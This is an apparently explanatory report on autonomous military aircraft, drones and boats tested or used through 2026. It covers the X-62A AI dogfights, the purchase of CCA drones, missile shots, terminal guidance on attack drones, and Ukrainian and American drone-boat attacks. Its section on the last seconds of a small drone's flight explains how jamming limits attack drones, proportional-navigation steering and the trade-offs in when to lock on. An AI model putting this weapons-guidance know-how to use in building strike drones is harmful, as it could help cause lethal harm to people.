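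The best-known flight followed on 2 May 2024, with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall in the front seat. Copp, who was allowed to watch, describes speeds above 550 miles per hour, turns at 5 g, and a crewed F-16 that came within 1,000 feet. The U.S. Air Force's *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* refers to a "simulated threat" and says that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls. Kendall said afterwards that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, but watching it manoeuvre for an hour is weak evidence for that.

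### Why flight differs from the simulator

Public accounts of how the X-62A's flights differed from simulation are mostly general. Valpiani spoke of "many deviations" from simulation, even with near-perfect data about the opponent. Shield AI gives one concrete example from early flights, in which pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot and suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target.

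Closing speed determines how long a jet has to aim, fire and turn away. In the AlphaDogfight Trials the gun had a range of 3,000 feet, and Shield AI's rules end a fight at 1,000 feet. A jet closing at 500 feet a second crosses the 2,000 feet between those limits in four seconds, while one closing at 100 feet a second takes twenty. Shield AI's engineers added the pilots' rule to training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no figures.

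This may have been a fault in the reward more than in the physics. A simulator can model the jet accurately and still reward an approach that no pilot would accept. The usual remedies for the gap make the simulator more realistic or the agent less dependent on it, but they don't fix this kind of fault, because somebody has to notice the behaviour and change the reward.

For errors in the physics, the most direct remedy is system identification: engineers give the real aircraft known commands, record its response, and adjust the simulator until it responds the same way. Take roll. A simple model of how a jet builds up to a commanded roll rate *p*c is

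*p*(*t*) = *p*c × (1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*))

where *τ* is a time constant. After *τ* seconds the aircraft has reached 63% of the commanded rate. If the simulator uses 0.3 seconds and the flight recorder shows that the real jet takes 0.4, the engineers change *τ* to 0.4 and train again. The Air Force Research Laboratory mentions that X-62A flights produce data for improving the vehicle models as well as the agents. The method can correct only what the model's equations include, though. No value of *τ* will reproduce the wake of the jet in front.

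A residual model deals with some of what is left. The engineers keep the hand-written physics *f* and add a correction *r*, learned from the difference between what the simulator predicted and what the vehicle did:

next state = *f*(state, command) + *r*(state, command)

Training then continues in the corrected simulator. The correction is accurate only near the conditions covered by the data, so one fitted to gentle turns may be useless in a violent turn.

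With randomised simulation, designers vary the physics from run to run, as the ETH team did with its boats, instead of trying to get it exactly right. A policy that copes with all the variants is more likely to cope with the real vehicle, provided the real physics falls within the range. Tactics can overfit to a simulator just as steering can. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023), from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, warns that air-combat agents can fail in environments only slightly different from the one they trained in. It proposes training them in several different simulators.

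Finally, a team can fly the agent, find the fault and retrain it. Copp describes feeding flight data back into the simulator for the agent to learn from, and ACE engineers sometimes revised the flight software within a day. Such quick changes carry a risk, because fixing one fault can introduce another and the new version has not been tested in flight.

### Dodging a missile that wasn't there

In autumn 2025, a project called Have Remy used the X-62A to test AI agents trained in simplified simulations with randomised conditions. Lockheed Martin and students at the Test Pilot School trained the agents to evade surface-to-air missiles. According to Aerospace America, which gives the fullest account, Lockheed produced dozens of agents, the best of them advanced through more detailed simulators, and at least five were used in about half a dozen flights. The crew took off by hand, chose an agent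 and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then flew until it had dodged the simulated missile, been hit, or exceeded a safety limit.

The agent mostly did what the students expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. Once, to go left, it banked right and pushed, where a pilot would have banked left and pulled. The negative g lifted the crew out of their seats. Lieutenant James Wang, who was in the front seat for one of the flights, called it "extremely nauseating". The manoeuvre might be fine on an uncrewed jet, but it shows that a policy can find solutions its users wouldn't think to test for.

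Aerospace America's account makes clear that the AI was responding to a missile generated by software. The flights therefore did not test detection, although Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) says the AI detected the missile. Nobody published an evasion rate, which would mean little because some scenarios were impossible to survive. The participants wanted to know whether behaviour learned in the simulator carried over to the aircraft, and they agreed that it did. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and calls the transfer "robust". It does not report how far the real flight paths departed from the simulated ones, which is the obvious measure of transfer.

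### Drone racing, where the numbers are public

Full results are available only for much smaller aircraft. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes Swift, a learned controller for a racing quadcopter. Swift flew with an onboard camera and inertial sensors against three human champions, who had a week to practise on the course. It won 15 of 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time, by half a second.

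The lap times are better evidence than the wins, because a drone evenly matched with the pilots would still have had about a one-in-five chance of winning 15 or more of 25 races.

Swift is also the clearest published example of the use of residual models. The team flew the drone on the real course, recorded its actual position with motion capture, and fitted two corrections, one for errors in the drone's estimate of its position and one for errors in the simulated flight dynamics. The team then continued training the policy in the corrected simulator.

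Swift lost ten of its 25 races, four after colliding with the other drone, four after hitting a gate, and only two because it was slower. At least eight crashes in 25 races is tolerable for a small quadcopter but would have ended the X-62A programme.

In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a race in Abu Dhabi, using a single forward-facing camera. According to the university, the drone's neural network sent commands directly to the motors, without a conventional autopilot. This gave the learned software more direct control than it had on any of the fighters. The win also weakens the argument that learned control of a fast aircraft works only under laboratory conditions.

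But in a race, the gates are at known positions, and the drone can practise the same course millions of times in simulation. Swift's policy did not even observe its opponent, so it was in effect flying a time trial with another drone on the course. In a dogfight, the target is another aircraft, whose pilot tries to move unpredictably. The racing results show that simulation training plus real-world corrections can produce superhuman flying on a known task, but they offer almost no evidence about performance against an adversary who changes the task.

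### From a data link to a live sensor

In May and June 2025, the German company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab put Helsing's AI agent, Centaur, in control of a Gripen E fighter for three flights, with a safety pilot aboard. A year earlier, the X-62A's operators had told Copp that no other country had an AI jet like theirs. Centaur flew beyond-visual-range manoeuvres and cued the pilot to fire, but no weapons were fired. On the third flight the opponent was a crewed Gripen D. Saab says the team varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and turned off command-and-control data for some runs. The companies reported the results themselves and published no win rate.

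Copp also wrote that there was no indication that China had tested outside a simulator, but in March 2023 the South China Morning Post had already reported a real-world fight between two small drones, one controlled by AI and the other by a person on the ground. The AI won in about 90 seconds. The researchers, from the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre, were describing their own test, and small drones are very different from fighters, but the test does show that the Chinese work had moved beyond simulation.

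The US Air Force's VENOM project was supposed to supply the missing sensors. Hefron said in 2024 that its six modified F-16s would be able to sense their surroundings in ways the X-62A could not. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, still described VENOM as a plan. It also noted that the X-62A had flown without real-world sensors, a contested environment or uncooperative opponents.

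The X-62A has since closed part of that gap. In April 2026, in a programme called HAVE HEAT, it carried an infrared search-and-track pod, which detects other aircraft by their heat. An agent used the pod's live data to intercept a crewed T-38 trainer. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The Air Force's statement, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, confirms the test but does not give the number of intercepts.

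Missing details make it hard to judge how much this adds. Lockheed says the aircraft carried out 27 intercepts but doesn't report how many it attempted, so the success rate is unknown. It is also unclear from either statement whether the T-38 tried to get away. And reaching an attack position is easier than staying behind a jet that is turning hard at close range. Still, the agent relied on what its own aircraft could detect, which no ACE agent had done.

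In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, the base's spokesman makes a slightly different comparison, saying that human operators had locked onto the targets in the earlier dogfights. Hefron, who was running the programme, described the data link in more detail, so that account is probably more reliable. In both accounts, the earlier agents did not find their targets themselves.

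The table sets out what each test of a full-size fighter involved.

| Flights | Opponent | Source of target data | Weapons | Who reported the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | Simulation | Simulated | DARPA and the Air Force; no scores |
| X-62A, September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Data link from the opponent | Simulated | DARPA and the Air Force; win–loss record withheld |
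| Gripen E with Centaur, May–June 2025 | Crewed Gripen D on the third flight | Included command-and-control data, off for some runs | None fired; agent cued the pilot | Saab and Helsing; no win rate |
| X-62A, Have Remy, autumn 2025 | Simulated missiles | Simulation | Simulated missiles fired at the jet | Participants and Lockheed Martin; no evasion rate |
| X-62A, HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | Crewed T-38 | The jet's own infrared pod | None reported | Lockheed Martin (27 intercepts); the Air Force confirmed the test |

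Alongside HAVE HEAT, the Test Pilot School ran HAVE HOLIDAYS, which put a third-party agent on the jet and tested stronger rules to keep it within limits its operators had set. The school is now fitting RTX's PhantomStrike radar. An agent needs to know range to control its closing speed, and a radar measures range directly, which an infrared sensor on its own generally does not. The spokesman expected installation and some limited flights by the end of 2026, with more elaborate tests from early 2027.

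## What do the combat drones now entering service do on their own?

The X-62A will never be used in combat. The uncrewed jets the US Air Force is buying for combat are its two CCA designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury (the prototypes have a Y in front, as in YFQ-42A). People give the Fury orders, and its software works out how to carry them out. Nobody flies it with a remote stick and throttle, an Anduril executive said in Military Times' *Air Force unit executes test of Anduril's semiautonomous combat drone*.

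### From an order to a turn

A US Navy test on 11 December 2025 is the clearest public example. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) describes two BQM-177As, small jets the Navy normally uses as practice targets, flying off California under the control of Shield AI's Hivemind software. A virtual F/A-18, acting as their leader, ordered them to defend set patrol areas, and they responded when two simulated enemy aircraft moved towards those areas.

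NAVAIR doesn't describe the calculation, but a simple version would compare arrival times. Suppose an intruder is 60 kilometres from the patrol area and flying at 250 metres a second, so it will arrive in four minutes. A drone 30 kilometres from the area, flying at 200 metres a second, needs two and a half minutes, so the software can wait up to 90 seconds before sending it. The software then picks a heading, speed and height and passes them to the autopilot. The Navy and Shield AI had first tested the lower part of this chain in an August flight that covered control laws and basic behaviours.

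A Navy official called the BQM-177A "fully autonomous" in this test. It carried out its task on its own, but the leader assigned that task.

On a CCA, such commands pass through A-GRA (the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture), the interface standard between the mission software and the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes the mission autonomy as "software sold separately". Every vendor must keep complying with A-GRA so that the Air Force can move any vendor's software between aircraft types.

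A standard interface lets different aircraft accept the same command, but they may respond to it differently. Sun and Tan's simulated missile fights showed that changing only the autopilot can make tactics much less effective. The Fury and the Vengeance are quite different airframes, so tactics tuned on one may need retuning on the other. Anduril's YFQ-44A has switched between two companies' software in flight, but that was on a single aircraft, so it did not test whether tactics transfer between airframes.

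### A year of demonstrations

In February 2026 General Atomics flew its YFQ-42A under Sidekick, mission software from Collins Aerospace. Taylor reports that the crew switched on the autonomy from a ground console and A-GRA carried data between Sidekick and the aircraft's systems. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026), released the same month, reports that the company's software passed all its test points on the rival prototype. Both flights mainly tested whether one company's software could run another company's jet.

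In April, airmen from the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit ran YFQ-44A flights from a rugged laptop. According to Anduril, they used it to load mission plans, start the automatic taxi and take-off, and give the aircraft new tasks in the air. In July, the unit held another exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, with crewed aircraft in the local airspace and simulated scenarios. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports that the Air Force's independent operational testers watched, and that their commander hopes to use data from such exercises for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process".

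The Air Force plans to use the F-22 as its first airborne controller for CCAs. An F-22 pilot had already directed an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone, in a trial described in The War Zone's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A. The pilot gave "high-level directives", and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026).

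A "high-level" command could be "fly to this point" or "keep the enemy out of this area", but the second leaves far more to the software. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the combat tasks or the software. Shield AI said in November that the software was Hivemind, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*.

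Shield AI announced another first at the same time. It said that on 26 October Hivemind had flown several CCAs in formation and carried out joint tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. This is closer than any earlier demonstration to how the Air Force wants to use CCAs, because the aircraft had to coordinate with each other as well as obey a person. But UA.News' *US Air Force CCA drones fly in formation for first time* points out that the company did not say how many aircraft flew or which type. Shield AI also published no results, so it isn't possible to tell whether the tactics would have worked.

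| Date | Aircraft and software | Task | Simulated or undisclosed | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Two BQM-177As, Hivemind | Defend patrol areas | Lead fighter and both enemies simulated | US Navy, Shield AI |
| February 2026 | YFQ-42A, Sidekick | Follow commands from the ground for over four hours | Content of the commands undisclosed | General Atomics |
| Early October 2026 | One YFQ-44A, Hivemind | Follow an F-22 pilot's directives | Combat tasks simulated; details undisclosed | US Air Force; Shield AI named the software |
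| 26 October 2026 | Several CCAs, Hivemind | Formation flight and beyond-visual-range tactics | Number and type of aircraft undisclosed | Shield AI |

The next step is a large exercise, in which a CCA has to operate alongside many other aircraft. Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, developed with Australia, reached this step first. It flew with F-35s, F-15EXs and other aircraft in Valiant Shield, a Pacific exercise that ran from 22 June to 1 July 2026, according to AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise*.

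The two American designs were due to follow in December at Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida. UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to Florida's Emerald Flag exercise* reports that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew there from Nevada. In September, an officer of the Experimental Operations Unit had said that the Air Force had not yet used these aircraft in a large-force exercise "for real". Emerald Flag usually focuses on airborne networks and command links, so it should test whether orders reach the jets more than how well they fight.

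### Which functions are learned?

The companies describe what their mission software does but not how they made it. Shield AI (2026) states that, unlike "traditional autopilots", Hivemind takes the role of a human pilot, reroutes around moving obstacles, carries out tactics with other aircraft and responds to unexpected conditions. Either a learned policy or hand-written rules combined with a route-planning algorithm, like those in car navigation systems, could do all of this. Hand-written rules would be enough for the patrol example above, which needs only two divisions and a subtraction.

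Neither the behaviour in these demonstrations nor the labels can show whether the software was trained or written by hand. The Navy's phrase "AI-enabled" covers both. Taylor's account of Sidekick doesn't mention training. Shield AI has not said publicly which of Hivemind's functions on the CCA, if any, came from reinforcement learning.

This matters for testing, particularly because the software may change quickly. UA.News reports that Shield AI expects the Air Force eventually to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. One night leaves little time to look for new faults, especially if the update retrains a network and changes its behaviour in situations the update wasn't meant to affect.

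### Production before proof

In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for the FQ-42 and the FQ-44, four months ahead of schedule. It expected to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. By October it had raised its target to 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032, out of an eventual fleet of 1,000, according to ExecutiveGov.

The Air Force bought the mission software separately. Six companies (Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) hold six-year contracts that let them compete for work. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won funding for the first of two six-month contests, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs.

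The Air Force committed to production before a CCA had fired a missile, before a fighter pilot had directed one of its new jets in the air and before several had flown tactics together. Buying the airframe early is easier to defend when poor tactical software can be replaced without scrapping the aircraft. But the service will own many of these jets before anyone outside can judge how well they fight. Its fiscal 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million for CCA procurement and $1.37 billion for research and development.

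### Missile shots from uncrewed jets

Turkey and Australia both fired air-to-air missiles from uncrewed jets in December 2025, before the United States did (Trevithick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*). Turkey's Kizilelma launched two Turkish-made Gökdoğan missiles, one at a real target drone. Later that month, Australia's MQ-28 hit a jet-powered target with an AIM-120, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile. Trevithick does not say who authorised either shot.

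In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired the first CCA shot, an AIM-120, over the Mojave Desert. The target was virtual. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the missile was inert. Anduril told Trevithick that the jet took off, the company's Lattice software received a track of the target, an operator ordered the jet to engage, and the jet fired.

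So a person chose the target and ordered the attack. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that a CCA can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These claims are compatible if the person decides whether to attack and the machine then carries out the steps. Neither specifies how much time can pass between the order and the launch, or how much the situation can change in between.

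In November a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, a first for an aircraft of this kind, according to Rogoway (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*. Carrying missiles inside keeps the jet's radar signature small. The shot took place on the Navy's China Lake range, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. Rogoway does not say who ordered the shot, but the Air Force's July statement about human operators covers the whole programme.

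These shots show that a missile can leave the aircraft safely and that a person's order can pass through the software to the weapon. The Turkish and Australian tests went further because they had physical targets. But a target drone on a test range is expected, and nothing else in the area looks like it. Picking out an enemy among friendly and civilian aircraft is much harder, and the July shot did not test this because the software was given its target.

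### The last seconds of a small drone's flight

Small attack drones in Ukraine are far cheaper and more numerous than any CCA, and on many of them software takes over only at the end of the flight. Until then, a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. In the final approach, the drone uses what engineers call terminal guidance: the pilot marks a target on the screen and the drone follows it by itself, even if the radio link then fails.

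Jamming is the main reason for it, and the last stretch of the flight is the worst because a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres from the target and a jammer is beside the target. As the drone flies from 2 kilometres out to 200 metres, the jamming it receives becomes 100 times stronger and the pilot's signal weakens by about a third, so the jamming becomes about 150 times stronger relative to the pilot's signal. Low flight makes this worse, since hills and buildings block the pilot's signal. A fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone avoids the problem, but it adds weight and can snag or break.

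Delay is a second reason for interceptors, the small drones that chase other drones, to steer themselves. Video takes time to reach the pilot, and commands take time to return. With a total delay of a fifth of a second, a target crossing at 50 metres a second moves 10 metres before the interceptor reacts, which is several times the width of a typical attack drone.

The guidance has two parts, and usually only the tracker is learned. The tracker finds the target in each new video frame. It may be a neural network trained on pictures of vehicles or aircraft, which can find the target again after smoke or a tree has hidden it. Older trackers search each frame for the patch that best matches the target's patch in the previous frame, which requires no training. A drone sold as having "AI guidance" may therefore contain very little learned software.

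The steering usually follows a hand-written rule called proportional navigation:

sideways acceleration = *N* × closing speed × turn rate of the line of sight

The line of sight runs from the drone to the target, and *N* is a constant, typically between 3 and 5. If the direction to the target stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two will collide, so the drone does not turn. If the direction drifts, the drone turns to stop the drift. At a closing speed of 25 metres a second, with the line of sight turning at 4 degrees a second and *N* = 3, the drone accelerates sideways at about 5 metres per second squared, or half a g.

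The timing of the lock is a compromise. With a camera 640 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, a vehicle 3 metres across covers about 6 pixels at 300 metres and 18 pixels at 100. Locking on at 300 metres leaves less time for a jammer to interfere, but with only 6 pixels on the target, the tracker can easily drift onto a bush. Waiting until 100 metres gives the tracker more detail, but the radio link has to hold for another eight seconds.

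Reliable success rates are hard to find. In June 2026 Shield AI (2026) announced tests in Spain with Destinus, a European drone maker, that included an "autonomous terminal maneuver" on an operator's command. The tests used the Hornet, an interceptor, in place of the Ruta, a strike drone that the companies plan to test in Ukraine next. Shield AI did not report the number of attempts or successes, and left repeatability and reliability for the next phase.

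The success rate reported for such a weapon also depends on which drones are counted. For example, a unit might launch 100 drones, of which 50 get close enough to see a target, 40 lock on and 32 hit. The tracker's maker could truthfully claim 80% by counting only the drones that locked on, although only 32% of those launched hit a target. Measuring what terminal guidance adds would require the same counts for drones without it, flown against similar targets under similar jamming.

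## What have autonomous surface vessels done at sea and in war?

Unmanned ships crossed oceans years before the first of the new uncrewed jets (CCAs) flew, and Ukraine has sunk warships with unmanned boats. These were mostly different vessels. Ships of 40 metres or more made the ocean crossings in peacetime, using their own navigation software. The boats used in war are small, and where the operator's role is known, a person was usually steering remotely.

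### From Sea Hunter to Seahawk

In 2016, DARPA and the contractor Leidos launched Sea Hunter, a 40-metre trimaran designed to follow submarines for weeks at a time with nobody aboard. In 2018 it navigated itself from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back. Leidos said afterwards that people from an escort vessel had boarded it only briefly, to check the electrical and propulsion systems.

The Pentagon's Ghost Fleet Overlord programme, which began at about the same time, put autonomy software on commercial supply ships. In 2021 one of them, Nomad, sailed 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to California through the Panama Canal, and the Department of Defense reported that 98% of the voyage was in autonomous mode. Most of such a voyage is open ocean, the easiest part, so the percentage is less impressive than it sounds. If it refers to distance, the other 2% is about 88 nautical miles, roughly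 twice the length of the canal.

Sea Hunter and the Overlord ships could carry a crew when necessary. DARPA's Defiant, a 55-metre ship built by Serco, can't, because it has no bridge, bunks or anything else that people need. Nobody can repair a pump aboard in mid-ocean, so the ship has to keep going when individual machines fail. When DARPA christened Defiant in August 2025, the ship had not yet undergone the long demonstration at sea that would test this.

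Sea Hunter crossed the same stretch of the Pacific again in 2026, after RIMPAC, a large naval exercise off Hawaii. According to Leidos's account in ON&T's *Sea Hunter and Seahawk Hit Milestones at RIMPAC*, it operated autonomously for more than 2,000 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor to San Diego. It had already covered that distance in 2018. Doing so without anyone having to board the vessel or take control would be an advance, but Leidos does not report how often people did either.

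Its sister ship Seahawk has gone further towards ordinary naval service. The Navy sent both ships and two others to the Western Pacific in 2023. In 2026 Seahawk became the first medium unmanned surface vessel (MUSV) to deploy with an aircraft carrier when it joined the strike group of the Theodore Roosevelt. Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* quotes Bryan Clark, a retired submarine officer at the Hudson Institute, as saying that such ships have "progressed from science project to become part of the operational fleet".

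Leidos says that Seahawk, operating with the strike group, can steer around forbidden zones, avoid other ships under the international collision rules, and switch to another communications path if one fails. It says the ship also followed a series of waypoints without GPS and stayed on track when the signal returned. Leidos doesn't give the duration of that test, which matters because a ship that estimates its position from its own speed and heading builds up error as it travels. If the error is 1% of the distance, the ship is 200 metres off after 20 kilometres and 5 kilometres off after 500.

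People chose the waypoints and could also control the ship remotely. Leidos does not say whether it trained any of these functions or wrote them all by hand.

The Navy did not tell Breaking Defense what it wanted to learn from the deployment. Clark expected Seahawk to do surveillance and perhaps electronic warfare, and pointed out that the carrier is faster and could leave it behind. He also thought that medium vessels might need refuelling more often than the other ships in the group, and the tankers that refuel ships at sea are vulnerable. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at RAND, doubted that Seahawk would use weapons yet.

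### The seven-company trials

In March 2026 the Navy replaced its Modular Attack Surface Craft programme with a "marketplace" in which companies offer ships that already exist or are nearly ready. The U.S. Navy (2026) picked seven companies for trials at sea: Sea Machines, Leidos, Saronic Technologies, Galliano Marine Services, PacMar Technologies, Birdon and Huntington Ingalls Industries (HII). Each company whose ship passes receives $15 million and may compete for production orders.

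According to The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026), the Navy asked for ships that can carry up to 25 metric tons of cargo for 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, in waves of up to about eight feet. The speed is probably the hardest requirement to meet, because water resistance rises roughly with the square of a ship's speed, so doubling the speed roughly quadruples the fuel burned per mile. The required endurance is modest, since the ship would cover 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in 100 hours, or just over four days.

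None of these numbers measures autonomy, because a ship could meet all of them while an operator ashore took over every hour. A requirement for the software might limit operator interventions per thousand miles in busy water, but the published list has nothing like that.

The Navy had planned to finish testing by October. At the end of November, The Maritime Executive wrote that the trials should end in December, so there were no results to compare. A court had also ordered the Navy to reconsider its exclusion of another company, Saildrone, though the trials could continue in the meantime. The Navy hopes to lease or buy the first ships in fiscal year 2027.

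### Ukraine's attack boats

Ukraine's military intelligence service operates the Magura, and the country's security service, the SBU, operates the Sea Baby. In their basic form, both are low, fast boats packed with explosives. Between 1 February and 5 March 2024, Magura boats sank three Russian warships: the missile corvette Ivanovets, the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov and the patrol ship Sergei Kotov. The SBU says that Sea Babies carried out the July 2023 attack on the bridge between Russia and occupied Crimea. Ukrainian military intelligence claims that Maguras armed with missiles shot down Russian helicopters in December 2024 and two fighter jets in May 2025.

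The Aviationist (2026) reports that the campaign forced Russia to move significant parts of its Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea and to spend heavily on harbour defences.

Very little of this is evidence for autonomous control. The boats carry cameras and a satellite terminal, and remote pilots steer them by video. When the SBU showed journalists an improved Sea Baby in October 2025, operators controlled it from a van. The SBU also advertised AI assistance in telling friend from foe, but that is a sensing function, and a person still steered the boat. An autopilot may well hold the course during the approach, which can take many hours, but neither service has published how much of the steering it does.

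The boats could not finish a mission by themselves, and their dependence on a communications link was obvious early on. In September 2022, Ukrainian boats on their way to Sevastopol reportedly lost their connection because the Starlink satellite network did not cover the waters around Crimea. Elon Musk, whose company runs Starlink, has said that he refused a request to switch it on there.

Remote control has advantages against a warship that is turning and shooting. Pilots can send several boats one after another, watch where the first one hits and aim the next at the damage. Software could in principle do the same, but the sinkings don't show that it has.

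### Patrols against Iran

The United States used drone boats in war for the first time in the modern era during its 2026 conflict with Iran. In March, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed that it was patrolling with the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a speedboat about five metres long made by the Maryland company BlackSea. A spokesman said the boats had logged over 450 hours under way and more than 2,200 nautical miles (Jeans, 2026, *US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran*).

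Dividing the distance by the time gives an average speed of about 4.9 knots, or 9 kilometres an hour. That is slow for a speedboat but reasonable for a patrol, in which a boat mostly waits and watches. The same average could come from a boat that cruised steadily at 5 knots or from one that spent a tenth of its time at 30 knots and the rest at about 2.

The 450-hour total shows that the boats worked for a useful amount of time in a war zone, in some of the hottest and saltiest seawater anywhere. It does not show how long one boat can run without help, because CENTCOM did not say how many boats there were. A single boat would have to run for nearly 19 days to log 450 hours, but ten boats would need only 45 hours each. The statement also leaves out how often people took over and whether they were steering all along, so the miles logged cannot show whether the boats were autonomous or remotely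 piloted.

The record of failures is also missing. Jeans reports, citing a source briefed on the matter, that one GARC became inoperable in a failed test in the Middle East that same month. Jeans also reports several earlier accidents in tests in 2025.

### The Apache rescue

On 8 June 2026, an American Apache helicopter went down off Oman, and a Corsair drone boat picked up its two crew members. The Corsair is a 24-foot diesel boat made by the Texas company Saronic. It carried them to another spot on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up. CENTCOM's spokesman said the command had used whatever was closest and quickest, according to TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew*. Task Force 59, the Navy unit that operated the boat, mostly uses its drones for surveillance.

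Accounts differ on whether the boat rescued the crew autonomously. OECD's *AI-Enabled Drone Boat Rescues Downed US Pilots Near Oman* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, states that the boat "autonomously located and rescued" them. But *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push* (Beattie, 2026) reports that military officials described "an operator piloting from afar". A Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, *What to Know About Drone-Boat Maker Behind Iran Helicopter Crew Rescue*, also calls the boat remotely piloted. Beattie's account is better evidence because it comes from the people who ran the operation.

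It is unclear how the two aviators were found. ABC News' *Unmanned drone boat rescues 2 US crew members after helicopter shot down* cites an official as saying that the drone located them and that they then climbed aboard. That could mean that software detected them in the camera image or that a person saw them on a screen. TWZ suggests that the Corsair's automatic detection would have helped, but nobody has confirmed that it did. The rescue is good evidence that a small unmanned boat can carry people to safety, but we can learn little from it about the boat's software.

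### The strike on Bandar Abbas

On 12 July, three Corsairs loaded with explosives hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas, Iran's main naval base on the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026) includes a video of about 25 seconds, filmed from above and from one of the boats. It shows a small submarine hanging from a gantry near the point of impact. The video ends just after the explosions, so the damage is hard to judge. The Aviationist reports that people who matched the images to maps placed the boats deep inside the base.

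CENTCOM does not describe the operator's role. The Aviationist writes that the boats approached "independently", but boats under remote control would look the same from the air. gCaptain (2026) notes that a Corsair can operate autonomously or under remote supervision.

The video includes pictures from the onboard camera, and since the boat blew up, it almost certainly transmitted them during its approach. A data link was therefore working close to the pier, and an operator could have been watching, and perhaps steering, until nearly the end, though the video doesn't establish that anyone did steer. The target was a fixed structure at a known position, so even a fully autonomous boat could have reached it with an ordinary autopilot and satellite navigation, without a learned controller, if nobody interfered with the signal.

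Conditions were also favourable. gCaptain lists air defences, coastal radars and small boats among the other targets of that day's strikes, so some of the forces that might have stopped the Corsairs were under attack. Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Navy Corsairs Just Conducted Its First Kamikaze Drone Boat Attack* (2026) points out that Iran seems to have had none of the harbour defences that Russia began building after Ukraine's attack of October 2022. It estimates that a Corsair costs $1 million to $1.2 million, less than a cruise missile but many times more than a guided bomb. An American aircraft could probably have dropped such a bomb there at little risk. The boats make more sense where aircraft can't get close, but defences there, including jamming, are likely to be stronger.

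Iran has also used such boats. Jeans counts at least two Iranian sea-drone attacks on oil tankers in the first month of the war.

### Interception and swarms

A moving boat is a harder target than a pier. Suppose a drone boat that can do 35 knots chases a boat 5 nautical miles ahead that is fleeing at 25 knots. The gap closes at 10 knots, so the chase takes half an hour. In that time the other boat may turn, hide among fishing boats or head for shallow water.

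The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, ran a competition for small autonomous boats called PRIME. HII built two Watcher boats for the competition, equipped them with its Odyssey control software, and tested them at sea in December 2025. In 2026 HII announced that DIU had recognised the project as a success. MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* lists four kinds of test: contractor demonstrations, government-led assessments of the autonomy, trials of speed and handling in waves, and tests in a "degraded environment".

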